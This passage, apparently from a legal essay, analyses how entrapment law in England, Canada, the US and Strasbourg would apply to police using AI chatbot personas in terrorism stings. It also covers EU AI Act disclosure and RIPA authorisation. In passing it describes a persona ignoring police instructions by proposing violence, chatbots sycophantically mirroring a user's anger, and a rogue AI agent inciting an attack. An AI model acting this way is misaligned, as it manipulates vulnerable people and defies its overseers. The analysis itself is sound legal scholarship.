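A police force could hardly escape these rules by saying a machine made the suggestion. Lord Hoffmann, another of the judges in Looseley, wrote that a decoy may be "human or inanimate". The Strasbourg court's definition of incitement covers people acting on the security forces' instructions, which should include a company that runs personas for the police. In Jacobson, much of the inducement came from surveys, catalogues and letters sent in the name of organisations that didn't exist, and the court attributed all of it to the government.

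The outcome is less clear if a persona ignores its instructions, for example by proposing violence in the fourth month of a conversation after the police told it never to do so. The officers could argue that they acted in good faith, which matters in England and Canada. But the entrapment doctrine exists to stop the state from prosecuting crimes it has caused, and the persona would have caused this one. A force that deploys a system known to be unpredictable also can't easily claim to be surprised. A court would probably treat the persona's words as the state's, although a judge might be more lenient about a single stray sentence than about a pattern that nobody had checked for.

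Entrapment law would not help someone whom a genuine rogue AI agent had talked into an attack. Entrapment cases are about what the state did, and if no state was behind the agent, the agent's encouragement would at most reduce the sentence.

Mirroring is the greater risk. The inspector in Jacobson did it deliberately and with some effort, while AI chatbots often agree with their users unprompted. If a persona reflects a lonely person's anger back at him every day for a year, his lawyer can make the argument that succeeded for Jacobson. In the United States, the prosecution would then need evidence of predisposition from before the first message. Old posts praising ISIS would help, but the court gave little weight to Jacobson's lawful magazines, and a defence lawyer could argue that lawful posts deserve no more.

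### Mass contact and reasonable suspicion

The Canadian rule applies to offers of an opportunity to commit a crime, and an undercover officer may talk to someone before suspicion exists. A persona could therefore chat with 100,000 people and comply, if it made such offers only to people it already reasonably suspected. Asking people what they think of ISIS is probably not an offer, but asking them to send ISIS money probably is, because agreeing could itself be criminal. But someone has to judge, in each conversation, whether suspicion arose before the offer. If the persona makes that judgement, a court will want to know on what basis.

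A persona that made the same offer to everyone in a large chat group would be harder to justify legally. The Court of Appeal accepted that a "locality" can be electronic, such as a website, and that the police need not suspect each person they meet there. The Canadian court required the place to be defined more narrowly. A channel devoted to planning attacks might qualify under both approaches, but a general forum for religious or political debate almost certainly would not. Moving from a suspect to the people on his list of friends could also raise the Strasbourg court's objection in the German case.

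Even so, the suspicion requirement would filter out fewer harmless people than one might expect. In the earlier example, 98 per cent of the people a persona flagged were harmless, but all of them had said something incriminating. That may well amount to reasonable suspicion in law, since courts don't express the standard as a percentage. The requirement stops the police from tempting people for no reason, but most of the people they tempt could still be harmless.

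The entrapment defence in American federal law has no equivalent requirement. The FBI's 1980 guidelines, quoted in Jacobson, did contain one. Agents were not to offer an inducement unless they had a reasonable indication that the person was involved in similar crime or likely to be, or unless they had designed the opportunity to attract people already disposed to such crime. Norris writes that new guidelines after 2001 abandoned earlier restrictions on undercover operations. Internal rules also protect a defendant less than a legal test does, because the agency can change them.

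### What full transcripts can prove

In the Syed case, a schedule of 876 entries showed the judges who had pursued whom, which led them to reject his entrapment claim. His meetings with Abu Yusuf were less well documented, and only 40 seconds of one 40-minute meeting were recorded. An AI persona's written conversations could be recorded in full.

A transcript is most useful if it starts with the first contact by anyone working for the state. Suppose one persona befriends a man for six months and then introduces him to a second persona, which he asks for a weapon on the first day. The second persona's transcript alone would look like Syed's. The defence would also need the officers' instructions to the system, which the police or the company might try to withhold as trade secrets. The Strasbourg court has found a trial unfair where the judge deciding on entrapment had seen prosecution evidence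 that the defence had not.

AI could also provide evidence that human stings almost never do. A persona that has used the same approach on thousands of people leaves a record of how many went along with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of the people contacted was already disposed to commit the crime, and that 90 per cent of those agreed. If 30 per cent of the others also agreed, the share of those agreeing who had been disposed beforehand is

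0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25 per cent

If only 1 per cent of the others agreed, the share is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) ≈ 91 per cent

A jury that inferred disposition from agreement would usually be wrong in the first case and right in the second. The police could not measure these rates by trying the persona on random members of the public, since judges condemn that kind of virtue-testing. But past conversations with people who turned out to be harmless might give a rough estimate, and defence lawyers have good reason to ask for them.

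### Disclosure and authorisation

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. It exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The exemption does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service may not need the exemption.

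The exemption matters for a persona that passes as a human. A state-run agent posing as a rogue AI would already be telling people it was a machine, and Article 50 does not require it to say whom it works for. Even if the exemption allows a persona to hide that it is an AI, the persona can still incite a crime, and a court would judge separately whether the sting was fair.

Authorisation is the other safeguard. British courts consider whether someone with authority approved and supervised an undercover operation, though Syed's lawyers could not raise the point later because they had not raised it at trial. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 defines a covert source as a person who forms or maintains a relationship for a covert purpose. An AI system is not a person, so a police force might argue that an AI persona needs no such authorisation. The better reading is that the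 officer who runs the persona maintains the relationship through it. One officer might then need authorisation for thousands of relationships at once, and a supervisor who had to consider whether each was necessary could not approve them in bulk.
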